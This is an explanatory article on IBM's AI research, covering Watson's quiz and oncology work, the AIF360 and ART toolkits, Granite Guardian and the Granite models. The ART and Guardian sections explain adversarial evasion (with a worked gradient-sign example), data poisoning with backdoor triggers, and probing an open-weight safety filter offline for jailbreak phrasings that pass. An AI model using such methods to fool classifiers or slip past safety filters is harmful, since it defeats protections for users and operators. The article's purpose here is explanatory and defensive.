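# IBM's AI research, from Watson to the Granite models

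## Watson, from the quiz show to the hospital

IBM Research is the research division of the American computer company IBM. Its scientists publish academic papers, but the company also expects them to produce things it can sell. IBM sells mainframes, software and consulting, mostly to banks, insurers, hospitals, governments and large firms.

Most AI products contain a model, a program whose behaviour depends on both rules written by a programmer and numbers, called weights, learned from examples. During training, a procedure compares the model's guesses with known answers and adjusts the weights to improve the guesses. A model is open-weight if its developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run it, even if they don't release the training data. IBM kept Watson, its first famous AI product of this century, closed, but its later Granite language models are open-weight.

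### From clue to buzzer

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a decade later the company's research laboratory wanted another challenge. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) recounts that it had to match Deep Blue's public appeal and also matter to IBM's business. The laboratory chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which the host reads a clue and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer answers. The contestant gains the clue's dollar value for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one. Watson therefore had to estimate how likely its answer was to be right. It had about three seconds to do this and no connection to the web.

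IBM's team spent four weeks adapting the company's existing question-answering system, but it answered only 13% of 500 old clues correctly. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, it was right less than half the time. After further failures, the team adopted a new design, DeepQA, in late 2007. DeepQA combines more than 100 techniques for reading text, finding answers and weighing evidence, and no single technique determines the answer.

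The software first searches the clue for the word that names the kind of thing wanted ("country", "this maneuver") and for relations between the people and places mentioned. It also checks whether the clue is really two questions in one. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different type words, far too many for the team to build a special database for each. Looking facts up in databases could settle fewer than 2% of clues, so most answers had to come from ordinary prose.

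The software next uses several search engines to search a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. The right answer is among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. If the search misses it, no later step can add it. A quick scoring round that uses little computation then cuts the list to roughly 100.

For each remaining candidate answer, the software searches again with the candidate added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs grade the results. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and a retrieved passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but one that compares grammatical structure scores Nixon higher because he is the one receiving the pardon.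 Another scorer checks dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, it eliminates Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes.

Finally the software merges duplicates (Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe) and turns each candidate's scores into one confidence figure. It learns how to do this from past clues with known answers. The real calculation has many stages, but an invented miniature with two scores shows the principle. Let *a* measure how well the supporting passages match the clue and *b* how well the candidate fits the type of answer wanted:

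confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(−3 + 4a + 2b))

The numbers −3, 4 and 2 are the weights, and here they make passage evidence count twice as much as type. A candidate that scores 0.9 for passage evidence and 0.7 for type gets −3 + 3.6 + 1.4 = 2, which converts to a confidence of 0.88. On another clue, the best candidate scores only 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a sum of −0.4 and a confidence of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the program buzzes on the first clue but not the second. That threshold is a natural starting point because a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns. On a $1,000 clue, answering at 0.88 gains $760 on average, and answering at 0.40 loses $200. Watson also took the state of the game into account.

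Good confidence estimates can make even a mediocre system much more accurate on the clues it chooses to answer. Suppose two systems would each get 40% right if they answered every clue. A system with perfect confidence estimates that answers only the half it is surest of gets 80% of those right, while one with useless estimates stays at 40% however selective it is.

By the end of 2008, when DeepQA answered 70% of clues, it got about 70% of those right, but a single clue took two hours on one processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut that to three to five seconds, and by 2010 the share it got right had risen to about 85%. Past winners of the show typically won the buzzer on 40 to 50% of clues and got 85 to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, won the buzzer on an average of 62% of clues and got 92% of those right. The comparison with Watson is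 rough because only the human figures come from games against rivals competing for the buzzer.

### The match of February 2011

Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, faced Watson at IBM's laboratory. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, was in the audience when the match was recorded on January 14, 2011. It aired a month later. PBS (2011) reported final scores of $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

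Watson gave its most famous wrong answer on the final clue of the first game. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human contestants answered Chicago, while Watson, which had bet only $947, answered Toronto. DeepQA treats the expected type of answer as evidence rather than as a rule, so it could choose a Canadian city in a category about American ones. Watson's confidence was 14%, too low for it to have answered an ordinary clue, but every contestant must answer in the final round.

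Watson's speed on the buzzer caused an argument about fairness. Contestants must wait for a light before pressing, and anyone who presses early loses half a second. The humans had to see or anticipate the light, while Watson received an electronic signal and could press within milliseconds. In the second broadcast it was first to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). Jennings later said in TheWrap's *What ‘Jeopardy’ Champ Ken Jennings Learned From Watson* that he could not buzz with perfect timing every time he knew an answer, and a contestant from 2005 argued in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion* that the contest had been unfair. However, HPCwire (2011) noted that in the last game the humans sometimes buzzed first even when Watson already had the correct response, and Jennings led for part of that game.

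The complaint about the buzzer is valid for the margin of victory, which depended on both knowledge and reflexes. It does not apply to the earlier tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues, which had no buzzer and put the system in the range of past winners. Those tests are much better evidence than two televised games, and Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that so few games would be statistically meaningless.

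### Watson for Oncology

The team had named health care as a market before the match, and had some reason to think DeepQA could move to new subjects. On questions from a standard research evaluation, its accuracy was 51% before adaptation and 67% after. But adapting it meant retraining it on questions from that evaluation with known answers. Cancer medicine has nothing like *Jeopardy!*'s decades of clues and answers. Good oncologists disagree about the same patient, and a medical record shows only how the patient fared on the treatment given, not how they would have fared on another.

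IBM's solution was to have doctors supply the answers. Those for Watson for Oncology, its main cancer product, came from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A nurse or doctor enters a patient's details, and the system lists treatments as recommended (green), for consideration (orange or yellow) or not recommended (red). *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished, found that the recommendations rested entirely on training by a couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors. The system used text search, which had won Watson the quiz, only to attach supporting articles from the medical literature.

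STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer, where three specialists and five IBM engineers worked through scenarios, including what to offer a patient whose tumour had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors relied on their judgement in many of these scenarios because they had no trial to guide them. Later sessions were to use real patients' cases to reinforce this training, so the system learned which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred but not whether the patients lived longer.

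This made the product slow to update and biased towards the New York hospital's practice. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, called updating "a struggle" and mentioned one week when new research changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped it. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Andrew Seidman, another of the New York trainers, defended the bias as the next best thing to randomised trials because it came from vast experience. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, said the amount of data removed any bias, which did not fit how the product worked. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. It also said that hospitals could customise the system for local practice, and that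 it saved doctors time.

The strongest argument for Watson came from a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists and followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Patients there were getting something close to expert advice instead of a generalist's guess. That helped them if the advice was sound, but nobody on the staff was equipped to notice when it wasn't.

IBM's other large cancer project never reached routine use. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, set out to build its own adviser on Watson. According to CIO, the university's internal audit found that the centre spent $62 million, with almost $40 million going to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval. The auditors examined contracts and management but did not judge whether the software worked, as Becker's Hospital Review's *4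 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* pointed out, and IBM called the pilot "a success". Lynda Chin, who led the project and whose procurement the auditors criticised, described the technical difficulties to STAT. She said that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their shorthand and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal which kinds of patient respond to which drug. IBM responded that her work was separate from Watson for Oncology.

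That product also had critics inside the company. In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Gizmodo, Andrew Norden, then the division's deputy health chief, presented the slides in June and July 2017. They attributed the problem to training on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and on a few specialists' opinions instead of guidelines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM told Fortune (2018) that this was not an accurate or timely picture, and that 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products. Fortune added that no patients had come to harm. IBM also maintained that the recommendations drew on data from real patients. Both accounts may be partly true, since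 the bladder cancer training began with scenarios and was to move on to real cases. In neither account did the system learn from patients' outcomes.

### What agreement with doctors can show

IBM's main scientific evidence was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched that of a panel of doctors. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study, covered 638 breast cancers that a panel of specialists at Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India, had considered between 2014 and 2016. The researchers ran the same cases through Watson in 2016. Because treatments had changed in the meantime, the panel did a second, blinded review of every case where it had disagreed with Watson. The researchers counted a match whenever Watson listed the panel's choice under either "recommended" or "for consideration",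 and reported 93% concordance. Four of the eleven authors were current or retired IBM staff, including Norden, whose slides had listed the unsafe recommendations.

Enrico Coiera, who writes on health informatics, examined how the 93% figure was reached (Coiera, 2018, *Journal Review*). In the first comparison, the panel's choice matched Watson's top recommendation in only 46% of cases. Counting the "for consideration" list raised this to 73%, but the paper does not give the length of that list. The remaining 20 points came from the panel's review of its earlier decisions. Reviewing them was reasonable, but the panel reviewed only the disagreements. It might also have changed its mind about some of the agreements, so the figure could rise or stay the same but could not fall. Trained doctors had also read the records and coded them for Watson, which may well have been the harder task.

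Even if the 93% agreement rate were measured perfectly, it would show little about whether Watson helped patients. When Watson and the doctors agree, the patient gets the same treatment as before. Any medical benefit has to come from cases where the doctors see different advice from Watson, switch to it, and the patient does better as a result. A concordance study counts all disagreements as failures without measuring whether the doctors switched or the patient benefited. It also doesn't show whether a disagreement came from a bad suggestion by Watson or a bad decision by the panel.

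*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's advice with the treatment already given to 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China. The two matched in 54.5% of cases, and those patients survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. The researchers consulted Watson only after treatment, so this gap does not show that following its advice helps patients. The matching group also had more early cancers, with 21% at stage I or II against 8%. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for stage, but the adjustment cannot remove unrecorded differences between the groups. Of the 107 mismatches, 55 involved a single drug combination, common in China, that Watson did not offer. If it had, the match rate would have been 77.9%.

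Having experts judge treatments without knowing who proposed them is a fairer test than concordance. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, did this at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok, with IBM staff among the authors. They compared 313 pairs of treatments, one from Watson and one from the patient's own doctors. Where the two differed, a panel of cancer specialists judged them without knowing which was which. In 219 pairs the treatments were identical or both acceptable. In 47 only Watson's was unacceptable, in 19 only the doctors', and in 28 both were. Watson's option failed in 24% of all pairs and the doctors' in 15%. In one case the panel rejected a drug Watson had recommended for advanced lung cancer because of the risk of bleeding and the price. The panel judged by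 the hospital's own practice, which favours its doctors, so the gap probably overstates Watson's inferiority. Still, this is the most informative of the studies, and it suggests that Watson was competent but somewhat worse than the doctors it was meant to help. It did not measure whether patients did better either.

Norden had rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, telling STAT in 2017 that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because a parachute's benefit is obvious when the alternative is death, whereas the alternative to Watson was a doctor who, by Watson's own numbers, usually chose the same drug.

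### The sale, and the name

John Kelly, the executive in charge, said in 2017 that IBM had "bet the ranch" on health care, and the company had spent almost $5 billion since 2015 on buying health companies, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2018) reproduced. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. IBM did not disclose the price, which press reports put at about $1 billion. Much of what it sold was data and software from the companies it had bought, so the gap between the two figures does not measure what the cancer adviser lost. The new owner renamed the business Merative.

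IBM kept the Watson brand and in 2023 launched watsonx, a platform businesses use to build, run and monitor AI models, including Granite. Watsonx has little in common with DeepQA, the original Watson's question-answering system, apart from the Watson name.

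## Open-source tools for fairness and robustness

Outside researchers could compare Watson for Oncology's advice with doctors' choices, but they could not inspect the software behind it. In 2018, IBM Research published the code of two tools for checking other models. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) measures and reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) tests and defends models against deliberate manipulation. Both are libraries of code that programmers can call from their own programs, and both are free to use and change.

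### Measuring and reducing bias

A model trained on a bank's past loan decisions reproduces whatever prejudice those decisions contained. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) presented AIF360 in *AI Fairness 360* as a way to detect and correct this. The first release had 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms implementing techniques from eight published papers.

Suppose the bank approved 36 of the 60 men in its records and 12 of the 40 women, for approval rates of 60% and 30%. The statistical parity difference is the women's rate minus the men's, which is −0.3 here and would be 0 if the rates were equal. Disparate impact is the women's rate divided by the men's, which is 0.5 here and would be 1 if the rates were equal.

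Neither metric considers whether the applicants would repay. The equal opportunity difference does, because it compares approval rates only among those who would have repaid. If 40 of the men and 15 of the women would have repaid, and the bank approved 32 and 9 of them, the rates are 80% and 60% and the difference is −0.2. A bank often can't calculate this, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

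AIF360's algorithms can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs. Adversarial debiasing works during training. It adds a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make the second less accurate. Reject option classification changes outputs in the cases where the model is least certain, giving the favourable outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the rest. A company can use this method on a model it has bought and cannot retrain.

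Reweighing, one of the methods that work on the data, is the easiest to follow by hand. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count more than others in training. Each case gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Approved men make up 36% of the records. If sex and approval were unrelated, they would make up 0.60 × 0.48 = 28.8%, so each approved man gets a weight of 0.288 / 0.36 = 0.8.

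| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Refused men | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Approved women | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Refused women | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted approval rate is now 48% for both sexes (28.8 of 60 and 19.2 of 40). During training, a mistake on an approved woman counts twice as much as a mistake on an approved man. The model can still learn to refuse women more often if the records include something correlated with sex, such as part-time work.

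Bellamy and colleagues tested the fairness algorithms on 45,222 census records, 1,000 German credit records and 6,167 records of criminal defendants. They randomly split each dataset 25 times into training, tuning and testing sets. On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing made the predictions considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also helped but significantly reduced accuracy, and the researchers called it brittle. Two methods that adjust outputs to equalise error rates had very little effect. Improvements were more mixed on the criminal defendant data.

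The fairness figures varied much more from split to split than accuracy did, especially on the small German dataset. A company that measures bias only once, on a small test set, could easily mistake chance variation for improvement. Accuracy in these tests means agreement with the recorded outcomes, so where those records reflect prejudice, a fairer model may look less accurate simply because it disagrees with them.

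### Conflicting definitions

A developer's choice of metric can matter, even though the four metrics in the census experiment tended to move together. They cannot all reach their ideal values if the groups differ in the share of members who deserve the favourable outcome.

The reason is simple algebra. Let *t* be the share of people who would repay that a model approves, and *f* the share of people who would not repay that it approves anyway. Suppose the model is even-handed in the sense that *t* and *f* are the same for men and women. If a share *r* of a group would repay, then

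approval rate = f + (t − f) × r

In the example, *r* is 0.67 for men (40 of 60) and 0.375 for women (15 of 40), so the women's approval rate is lower by about 0.29 × (*t* − *f*). This gap closes only when *t* equals *f*, which means the model approves people regardless of whether they would repay. A perfect model, which approves exactly the people who would repay, has an equal opportunity difference of 0 and a statistical parity difference of −0.29. To equalise approval rates, it would have to refuse some men who would repay or lend to some women who would not.

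Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a 2017 proof by Kleinberg and others that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They also say that the public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over software that predicts reoffending was essentially about which metric was right. No calculation can settle that question, because the answer depends on why the groups differ. If women in the example repay less often because the bank charged them higher interest, the repayment figures reflect unfair treatment, and a metric that relies on them will hide it. If the cause is lower income, lending to more women may leave some with debts they can't pay.

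Having to make choices makes the toolkit hard to use. In early mock-ups of AIF360's web demonstration, users had to select a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics, which overwhelmed even people familiar with AI. IBM's designers reduced the first step to a choice between three datasets. Lee and Singh's 2021 study with industry practitioners found gaps that kept existing fairness tools from meeting practitioners' needs, according to *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025). Mim and colleagues examined 61 fairness tools and found that many are general-purpose and only a few are built for a particular field, such as health care. A hospital or lender that installs a general-purpose library still has to work out which groups to compare and which errors do the most harm.

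AIF360's defenders can reply that offering many metrics is an answer to the conflict. A library with a single metric would make the choice for its users, often without their noticing. *AI Fairness 360* argues that no metric is best in all contexts and that choosing one requires knowledge of the subject. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that people often commend AIF360 for its breadth and depth. Its creators also did not promise that software could define fairness. They wrote that their metrics deal with who receives which benefits and leave out, for example, compensation for past harm.

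This defence seems right, though limited. The library makes disparities visible and lets anyone with the same data repeat the calculation, which hospitals using Watson could not do with its recommendations. But it can't make an organisation act on the result, and a company that wants a good score can report whichever of the 71 metrics makes it look good.

### Attacks on models

ART deals with people who want a model to fail. In IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a page about the project, the threats fall into four types:

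- Evasion: the attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, so that a finished model gets it wrong.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance to plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears.
- Extraction: the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.
- Inference: the attacker uses the model to learn private facts about its training data, such as whether it included a particular patient.

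Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, concentrated on evasion and poisoning, and by 2020 the library covered all four.

Evasion works because many tiny changes to a model's inputs can add up. For example, a model might score loan applications on three inputs with weights 2, −1 and 3, and approve any application that scores above 0. An applicant with inputs 0.2, 0.8 and 0 scores 0.4 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.4 and is refused. If each input shifts by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the inputs become 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. The score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 to 0.2, and the model approves the application.

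The largest possible change is the size of the shift times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. It therefore grows with the number of inputs. In an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of just 0.01, a shift of 0.01 per pixel moves the score by 1, although a person might see no difference. A neural network is not a simple weighted sum, but for small changes it behaves much like one. Its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each input rises, takes the place of the weights. One of the simplest attacks in ART, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the gradient's signs:

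altered input = original input + shift × sign(gradient)

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient exactly. Without them, the attacker can train a substitute model and attack that instead, since inputs that fool one image classifier often fool another. The attacker can also estimate the gradient from the model's outputs on repeated queries.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training, labels the altered inputs correctly and trains the model on them too. In the example, the model would see the altered application labelled as a refusal. Training might then move the weights to 1, −1 and 1. The original application would score −0.6, and the worst shift of 0.1 per input would raise that by only 0.3, so the application would still be refused. However, a model with smaller weights also responds less to real differences between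 applicants. The protection also depends on which attacks the developer included in training.

Other defences in ART clean up inputs before they reach the model or flag inputs that look tampered with. Against poisoning, one defence groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network, because poisoned examples often form their own cluster. None of these is a permanent fix. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* that researchers regularly publish new attacks and frequently break existing defences. A robustness library that nobody updates can give false reassurance, since a model may pass every test in it and still be vulnerable to an attack published later.

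### Upkeep after the handover

IBM donated both libraries to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in 2020. A committee there voted on June 18 to host them, according to Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, who wrote about the donation for IBM. LF AI & Data announced the completed transfer in September in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020). AI Explainability 360, IBM's collection of methods for explaining models, moved at the same time. IBM's other trust toolkits include AI FactSheets 360, which deals with documenting models.

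No single company formally controls a project at LF AI & Data, so other firms should be able to contribute without working for a competitor. This happened to some extent with ART, which the foundation promoted from "incubation" to "graduate" status around the start of 2022, citing wide adoption and contributions from several organisations. Microsoft's security-testing tool Counterfit builds on libraries such as ART.

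By 2026 ART was better maintained than most of its rivals, though its development had slowed. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source robustness tools and called a project active if someone had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. On January 21, 2026, only five were active, including ART. Half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years, and ART's code dates from 2017. ART had 109 contributors, 74 attacks and 37 defences, and no other tool in the study had more than 13 defences. Its maintainers had closed 903 reported problems, taking 173 days on average, while the other four active projects averaged under 52 days.

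Later figures are less encouraging. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, checked on June 9, 2026, dates ART's last code update to December 12, 2025. After 179 days without an update, ART would have stopped counting as active that same week unless its code changed. The newest release in June 2026 was version 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which also counted about 27,700 downloads in 30 days. That release has a security flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*. One part of ART loads model files without a setting that blocks hidden code, so someone who supplies a malicious model for testing can take over the tester's machine.

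AIF360 is closer to dormant. Its last release, version 0.6.1, came out on April 8, 2024, according to RepositoryStats, and Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/Trusted-AI/AIF360* still listed it as the newest two years later. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, whose figures date from about mid-2025, lists only two code changes in a year. One IBM researcher had made about 45% of all changes to the project. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* shows a further update in November 2025 and 210 open issues.

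A lack of updates harms AIF360 less than it would harm ART, because the formula for disparate impact doesn't go out of date and nobody is working to defeat it. The practical risk is that the library will stop working with newer versions of related software. Its instructions list support only up to Python 3.11, released in 2022. People still use the library, with about 21,600 downloads a month according to Ecosyste.ms. Mim and colleagues found that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years, and AIF360 stayed active longer than that.

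### Granite Guardian

Both libraries come from a time when most models sorted things into categories. People can make a language model misbehave with a cleverly worded request. Only three of the 28 tools in Owotogbe and colleagues' study target language models. IBM's main tool for preventing such misbehavior is Granite Guardian, a language model that checks another language model's input or output. IBM made it by further training its open-weight Granite models.

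A developer picks a risk, and Granite Guardian returns yes or no, with a probability. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) list social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behaviour as risks in both questions and answers. Guardian also detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Rival systems such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma concentrate on harmful content, but Guardian also checks for made-up facts when a model answers from retrieved documents. In one example, the document says that Jonas Mekas, who was born on December 24, 1922, first showed an Andy Warhol film in July 1964. An answer that dates the screening to December 24, 1922 fails the check. Later versions also detect faulty calls to outside software, and developers can write their own criteria.

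Guardian's training data included 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses, each labelled by three people. The researchers then had people label another 1,000 examples on which the first version of the model was least certain. IBM describes the annotators as diverse, but all 18 in the published table lived in the United States. The annotators agreed least often about jailbreaks, so the model learned that category from the least reliable labels. IBM trained and tested the model only on English.

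The 2024 version of Granite Guardian scored an AUC of 0.871 for detecting harmful content and 0.854 for detecting made-up facts, ahead of the other open and closed models that Padhi and colleagues tested. AUC is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen bad text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In October 2025, Guardian was among the top three on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against documents.

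By May 2026 IBM had reached version 4.1 of Granite Guardian, which has 8 billion weights. It improved most at judging whether an answer follows a set of instructions. On one test its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on "yes" and "no" cases, rose from 0.458, which is worse than guessing, to 0.844. According to IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, it scored 70.29 at picking the best of several answers to tasks with checkable solutions, higher than every other model tested, including some with up to 70 billion weights. On safety, its original purpose, IBM describes it only as competitive with earlier releases.

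Scores like these can still mean many false alarms. A filter that catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.8. If 100 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, it would catch 80 of them but also flag 1,980 harmless ones, so 96% of its alarms would be false. A company can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then more harmful prompts get through. IBM recommends the main Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks where moderate cost and delay are acceptable, and smaller ones for faster filtering.

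Guardian is also vulnerable to the attacks that ART was built to study, and IBM warns that adversarial inputs may make it misbehave. Anyone can download its weights, so an attacker can try thousands of phrasings on a private copy and send the deployed system only the one that passes. A company can also run those attacks first and retrain its copy on the ones that succeed.

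## The open Granite language models

Granite Guardian belongs to Granite, IBM's family of open-weight language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes text by predicting one token after another. IBM markets Granite to businesses as cheap to run, able to work on their own computers and unusually well documented in how it was made, rather than as the most capable model available.

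The first version, Granite.13b.v1, was trained on 1 trillion tokens from 14 datasets, according to Red Hat, IBM's software subsidiary. Granite 3.0 came out in October 2024. That December, Soule and Bergmann (2024) of IBM announced that version 3.1 could take into account up to 128K tokens at once (its context length), or roughly 100,000 English words.

IBM released Granite 4.0, with a new design that uses less memory, in October 2025, Granite 4.1 in April 2026, and Granite 4.2 on August 25, 2026. Granite 4.2 comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion weights. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can shorten this step or switch it off. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes how IBM trained it, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that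 scores well. IBM also trained the two larger models on longer tasks, such as software engineering and searching for information.

Granite 4.2 was still the newest language family in IBM's model list on the sharing site Hugging Face on December 1, 2026. Version number 5.0 has so far appeared only on specialised models. IBM released one of these, the speech model Granite Speech 5.0 Turbo, together with 4.2. Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (December 2, 2026) covers another, the document-reading model Granite Vision 5.0.

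Sources give Granite 4.2's context length as 128K, 131K or 512K tokens. The first two are the same number, 131,072, counted in units of 1,024 or 1,000. IBM's model card (technical description) for the 30-billion-parameter model, *granite-4.2-30b* on Hugging Face, lists a native length of 128K and an extension to 512K. According to IBM's *Granite 4.2*, only that model has the extension. The native length is safer to plan with, because the card has no test results beyond it. On RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, the 30-billion-parameter model falls from 90 at 64K tokens to 81 at 128K, and the smallest model scores only 55 at 128K.

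### Memory and the hybrid design

Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. For each new token, an attention layer searches every earlier token for relevant information. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a record that grows with every token. The record holds two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which is used to measure relevance, and a value, which holds the content to pass on.

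Granite 4.0 replaced most of its attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which keep a state of fixed size however long the text is. In simplified form, each token updates the state like this:

new state = a × old state + contribution of the new token

The layer computes *a*, a number between 0 and 1, from the token itself, so the model can learn when to keep old information and when to let it fade. If *a* stayed at 0.9, only about 0.5% of a token's contribution would remain after 50 more tokens. A fixed-size state therefore can't preserve every detail of a long text. Soule and Bergmann acknowledge in *IBM Granite 4.0* that attention still has advantages, for instance when a model must learn a task from examples in the prompt. The hybrid models keep one attention layer for every nine Mamba-2 layers.

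An illustrative calculation shows how much memory this saves. Suppose a model reads 131,072 tokens, and each attention layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) with 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number. Then

memory per layer = 131,072 tokens × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 0.5 GiB

Forty attention layers need 20 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). If 36 of the 40 are Mamba-2 layers, the four remaining attention layers need 2 GiB, and the Mamba-2 layers add small states of fixed size.

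IBM claims that the hybrid design cuts memory use by over 70% for long inputs and several simultaneous sessions. In the example, the hybrid saves 90% of the memory used for the record, but the computer must also hold the weights, which take about 15 GiB for a model with 8 billion of them. One session then needs 35 GiB with the ordinary design and 17 GiB with the hybrid, a saving of 51%. Three sessions share the same weights, so they need 75 GiB with the ordinary design and 21 GiB with the hybrid, a saving of 72%. IBM's figure is plausible for a busy server, but someone running one short conversation on a laptop would save much less.

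When a prompt doubles in length, the number of comparisons attention makes between tokens quadruples, which slows the model down. The stored keys and values only double, although SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that attention's memory use quadruples.

The larger hybrid models also use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of the model's weights. Granite 4.0 H-Small has 32 billion weights but uses 9 billion for each token. This saves computation, though the computer still has to hold all 32 billion in memory.

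IBM later dropped the hybrid design. The 4.2 model card describes an ordinary transformer, and IBM built the 30-billion-parameter version from the 4.1 base model, so the change came with 4.1 at the latest. The 8-billion-parameter version has 40 attention layers with the same dimensions as in the example, so it needs 20 GiB of memory for a maximum-length text. The 30-billion-parameter version has 64 such layers and needs 32 GiB in addition to about 56 GiB for its weights. Together these exceed the memory of one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip.

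IBM Research says it designed 4.2 for "broad compatibility". Most software for running language models was written for transformers, and IBM had to work with several outside projects before they supported the hybrids. Customers gain convenience but lose the saving that IBM had made Granite's main attraction in October 2025. Those who work with very long texts can still download 4.0, and others can shrink the weights of 4.2 by storing them less precisely, as many do. IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* list on Hugging Face shows about 829,000 downloads for the three models in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers, against 128,000 for the three originals.

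### What the marks of trust establish

IBM presents Granite as safe for businesses to adopt, citing its licence, signed files, a bug bounty, an ISO certificate and disclosure of its training data. Each of these addresses a narrower issue than whether the model behaves well.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the language models without paying IBM, and offers no warranty. Some other Granite models have stricter terms. IBM trained one version of the new speech model on restricted data and allows only non-commercial use of it. IBM promises to cover, without limit, third-party claims that Granite's output infringes intellectual property, but only for output generated on its own watsonx.ai platform, so companies that run the models elsewhere carry that risk themselves.

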